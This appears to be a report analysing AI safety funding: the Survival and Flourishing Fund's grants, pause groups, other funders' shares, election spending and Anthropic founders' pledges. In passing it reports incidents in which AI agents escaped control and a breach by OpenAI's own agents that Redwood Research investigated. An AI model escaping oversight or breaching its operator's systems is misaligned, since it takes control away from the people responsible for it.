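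SFF awarded MIRI itself $543,000 in the second half of 2020 and $1,607,000 in 2025. The amount nearly tripled, but MIRI's share of the round fell from 15% to 5% because SFF's total funding grew much faster. MIRI was still primarily a research institute in 2020, so only the 2025 award can fairly be counted as funding for a campaign to halt AI.

### Pause groups and the Future of Life Institute

The 2025 list contains no award to PauseAI, its American counterpart PauseAI US, ControlAI or Stop AI. PauseAI and PauseAI US organise protests for a pause in AI development, and ControlAI lobbies politicians to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. None of the four groups existed when SFF published its 2019 and 2020 lists.

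Tallinn's money did reach pause campaigners in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists three such grants in its results for the second half of that year:

- $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", presumably the work of Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US
- $30,000 for the "Colbourn AGI Moratorium"
- $20,000 for PauseAI

Together they total $138,900, or 0.7% of the $21.29 million that SFF expected to distribute in connection with the round. The same list includes $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition, three times what PauseAI received.

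All three grants came through Lightspeed. SFF's own evaluators recommended nothing for any of the campaigns, but they may not have rejected them. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took these into account to avoid giving too much to groups that had applied to both. The evaluators may have thought the campaigns had enough money, or the campaigners may never have applied to SFF. Tallinn has funded PauseAI, but it is misleading to suggest that such groups were ever a significant part of what SFF supports.

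The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, received $370,000 through SFF in late 2020. By late 2023 it was funding other groups through the S-process alongside Tallinn. Its largest contribution was $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The institute was not among the 2025 recipients. It has little need for SFF's money, since most of its wealth came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021.

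Tallinn's grants don't always match SFF's recommendations. In 2023 he gave $1 million to physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the evaluators had finished. They recommended $223,000, less than a quarter of what he gave. Tegmark also leads the Future of Life Institute, but the money was for the university group, so it doesn't count as funding for the Future of Life Institute's campaigns.

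He could support pause groups in the same way without any of them appearing in an SFF round. SFF also lists only successful applicants, so ControlAI and PauseAI US may be missing from the 2025 results because the evaluators turned them down or because they did not apply. Weiss-Blatt reported that Stop AI relies on volunteers. SFF's records don't show who funds the other groups' current work.

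## How large SFF is beside other funders

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of $2.879 billion for the field's funding. She attributed it to five funders, and Coefficient Giving's share is more than nine times SFF's.

| Funder | Amount | Share of total | Share without Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034 million | 70.7% | – |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | 16.9% | 57.6% |
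| SFF | $216 million | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | 1.0% | 3.6% |

On these figures, SFF supplies about one dollar in thirteen. Excluding Coefficient Giving, it supplies one in four and ranks second to the Future of Life Institute and its related organisations. Macroscopic is a nonprofit concerned with AI misuse, conflict and the welfare of AI systems. Like Tallinn, it was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy.

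### What distorts the shares

The $2.879 billion combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections for 2026, so it is not a record of money spent. Weiss-Blatt's $30 million figure for Schmidt Sciences, for example, may include money that nobody has received yet. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers compiled in mid-2026, puts the foundation's giving at $10 million in 2025 and projects $20 million for 2026, which add up to exactly her figure.

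SFF looks smaller beside other funders in projections than in records of past giving, because Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic expect to grow quickly and SFF does not. Counting another funder's money twice, once when it moves to an affiliate and again when the affiliate spends it, can also make SFF look smaller.

Tallinn's gifts outside SFF may also be missing, unless they are the reason Weiss-Blatt's SFF figure differs from SFF's own. Besides the $1 million for Tegmark's research group, he gave $600,000 in January 2025 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists that gift under his name, separately from SFF's grants.

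Other errors make SFF look too large. The $216 million counted for SFF includes biosecurity, longevity and other causes, and some of it came from donors other than Tallinn. If AI's 86% share of the 2025 round held for every year, SFF's AI funding would be $186 million, or 6.5% of the total. If SFF's total were the $146 million in its round announcements instead of $216 million, its share would be about 5%, even counting every cause. Weiss-Blatt's five entries also leave out Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and directed over $60 million in 2025.

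### The Future of Life Institute's money

Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, but its accounts don't support adding its money to his. Doing so would more than triple his share of Weiss-Blatt's total, to 24%.

The Future of Life Institute was a small organisation before 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives its 2020 revenue as $482,479. SFF recommended $370,000 for the institute late that year, equal to 77% of that revenue, although some of the money may have arrived in 2021. Vitalik Buterin then gave the institute cryptocurrency, and its 2021 revenue jumped to $549.5 million. That is less than the $665 million Weiss-Blatt once added to her totals for the institute, perhaps because the two figures value the cryptocurrency at different times.

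The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Buterin as the institute's "largest donor by far" and gives him no role in its decisions. Tallinn, one of its five directors, has been on the board since the institute's founding and has donated in the past. His influence there comes from his vote and long association, and he could keep both without donating again.

The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations that year and a $150.8 million loss on investments.

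The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 suggest where some of the money went. That year the institute received $45.2 million, over 99% of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. (Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is a different organisation.) The institute attributes its long-term stability to an endowment from Buterin's gift, so the foundation probably holds part of that gift and pays it back to the institute as needed. If so, adding the 2022 grants to the later spending counts some of Buterin's money twice. Even if all $372.7 million were removed from Weiss-Blatt's total, SFF's share would rise only to 8.6%.

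The Future of Life Institute now spends more than SFF. Its expenses were $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants and $5.8 million for marketing and communications. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and ran no publicity campaign of its own.

### An independent estimate

The *AI safety funder bulletin* covers single years, which avoids some of the problems with a running total, but its figures are partly guesses. The smaller funders are grouped in one row here.

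| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others | $19 million | $30 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion |

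SFF's share for 2025 comes to 6.3%, based on an estimate written for people seeking grants. Excluding Coefficient Giving, it is 23%. Figures from Weiss-Blatt, a critic, independently give a similar overall share of 7.5%.

The 2025 share is probably still a little high. The bulletin is supposed to count only AI safety money, but its SFF figure is about the size of SFF's whole round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the outside tally behind the 86% figure, puts the AI part at about $29 million. The bulletin also omits the Future of Life Institute. Adding the institute's grants and removing SFF's other causes brings SFF's share to about 5%. The true share may be lower, because Coefficient Giving's $400 million covers only grants it has made public.

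SFF's expected share falls to 1.7% in 2026 because nearly every other funder plans to give more. Tallinn, Moskovitz and others also supplied the initial money for Lightcone Commons, a new programme that uses the S-process and expects to distribute $20 million. Even if Tallinn paid for all of it, his share of the 2026 total through the two programmes would be less than 3%.

These figures support one of the critics' points, that few people direct the money, whoever supplies it. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

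### How much grantees depend on SFF

SFF can provide a large share of one group's budget even when it provides a small share of the field's funding. MIRI, the large SFF recipient that most clearly campaigns on extinction risk, expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, according to MIRI (2025). SFF's $1.6 million award equaled 23% of that. MIRI treated the whole award as matching money, including the part SFF had recorded as a Speculation Grant.

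The award was nearly half of what MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser brought in. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, enough for MIRI to receive all the matching money. But MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two larger gifts early in the new year, $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. SFF supplied 10% of the combined $16.3 million, and Moskovitz supplied 61%.

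Before any of these gifts, MIRI also had about $10 million in reserve, enough to cover more than a year's spending. The SFF award helped MIRI plan for growth, but MIRI would have survived without it. MIRI's main recent backer is Moskovitz.

Lightcone Infrastructure depends on SFF much more. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than it earned from its own activities, mainly renting out its conference campus in Berkeley. SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it that year, or 42% of that gap. SFF also offered to add 12.5 cents to each donated dollar, up to $325,000. If the $1,311,000 included that pledge, the rest would still be about a third of the gap.

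Lightcone reported that many of its former institutional funders had stopped giving or cut back because of political or institutional constraints. It expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, roughly the size of SFF's 2025 award. For groups in this position, SFF's share of funding outside Coefficient Giving (a quarter) reflects Tallinn's importance better than its share of all funding (7.5%).

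Epoch AI is at the other extreme. Its list of large donations shows $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. SFF gave $646,000, all in 2026. Together, SFF's money and Tallinn's personal gift make up about 2.5% of the donations listed. Epoch does not lobby and takes no position on whether AI progress is good, so grants to it are also a poor example of doom funding.

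PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, had received several Speculation Grants and expected more, but SFF's main round in 2024 gave it nothing. That left it with funding only to the end of the year, and it had to appeal for donations (PauseAI US, 2024). The refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFF exists to finance demands for a halt. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) listed a recommended grant of $200,000 to the group, more than the three moratorium campaigns together received through SFF's 2023 results.

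### Whether the money explains public concern

Sacks also accused the donors of manufacturing public distrust of AI. The money does buy attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme for AI safety videos and other digital media, and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it.

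Some of SFF's grantees have reached large audiences. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched Palisade Research, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in an AI documentary's trailer, which had 5.8 million views. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. Lightcone counted more than 9 million views of the scenario and guessed that about 100 million people had seen or read something derived from it. SFF recommended $3.3 million for Palisade and Lightcone in 2025. If Lightcone's guess is even roughly right, a modest grant budget can reach a very large audience, and SFF's share of the field's money understates its influence.

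Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center plans to spend that amount on AI coverage by the end of 2027. SFF's $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025 would cover about 8% of that, even if Tarbell put all of it into the new fund. The Inquirer also described a longer effort to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging such institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously.

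Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, partly agree with Weiss-Blatt that the movement is top-down. They call it an elite-led project, unlike mass movements such as those for animal welfare or the climate, and say its close relationship with major donors helps explain its rise. They also credit its ideas, which a few researchers were developing well before the large donations arrived.

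Evidence that the public has accepted the message is much weaker, given how low extinction ranked in the Seismic Foundation's research. Most Americans support government rules for AI, but people can want rules for other reasons, such as a data centre next door or a child's use of a chatbot. The effort to recruit video makers was also only starting in 2025, when Sacks was already complaining about Americans' distrust of AI.

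People who take the money don't necessarily come to believe that AI would kill us. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype.

Scientists' statements don't settle the question. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and the economist Ben Bernanke endorsed MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A few grants can't plausibly explain why people with such different careers endorsed it, though recommending a book doesn't mean accepting its thesis. Most AI experts doubt that the danger is imminent, so donors have probably made the extinction view more prominent than expert support alone would have.

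Some of the alarm comes from AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI may be able to build its own successors without people in 2027. Hashim and Irwin (2026) quote that forecast in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* and attribute much of the recent backlash to incidents in which AI agents escaped control. Charitable grants did not cause those incidents, although funded groups may have helped publicize them.

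Another objection is that the money distorts the policy debate even if it changes few minds. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field. She argued that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her criticism also applies to the industry's money.

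### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and still had over $20 million. Those sums are well below the $125 million it reportedly raised in 2025. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Reporting by Hashim and Irwin's newsletter reportedly helped provoke the employees' protest.

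Political spending on the AI safety side has grown quickly. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Other donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism. Eliosoff said he began giving after seeing the fundraising by Leading the Future, an industry-backed group.

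The $48 million is more than SFF has recommended in any year, and over five times the $8.59 million its 2025 round recommended for campaigners, forecasters and demonstrators. But Curi does not name SFF or Tallinn among the donors. US law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving to election campaigns, which would normally exclude Tallinn, an Estonian. SFF does fund lobbying, which is separate from campaign donations, through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

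The $48 million covers a whole coalition, while the $28.4 million covers only one super PAC and its affiliates, and Meta has backed super PACs too. These figures therefore don't establish that safety donors have now outspent the industry. Anyone who explains public opinion by money also has to count the tens of millions that companies and investors spent to push the public, or at least politicians, the other way.

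### Giving after Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the pledges at the company's last private share price before the offering. At that price, they are worth more than 25 times Weiss-Blatt's total. But Anthropic's filing described the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with recipients still undecided. Amodei presented the pledge as a response to concentrated wealth, so much of the money may go to causes unrelated to extinction.

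Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices, which could be awkward for groups that want to restrain them. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to investigate a breach by OpenAI's own agents.

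The founders have not committed any of their money to SFF. The share sale matters to SFF mainly because it enlarged Tallinn's own fortune. If he gave away 1% of that fortune a year, that would be about $170 million, five times what SFF recommended in 2025. SFF set its 2026 budget before the sale.
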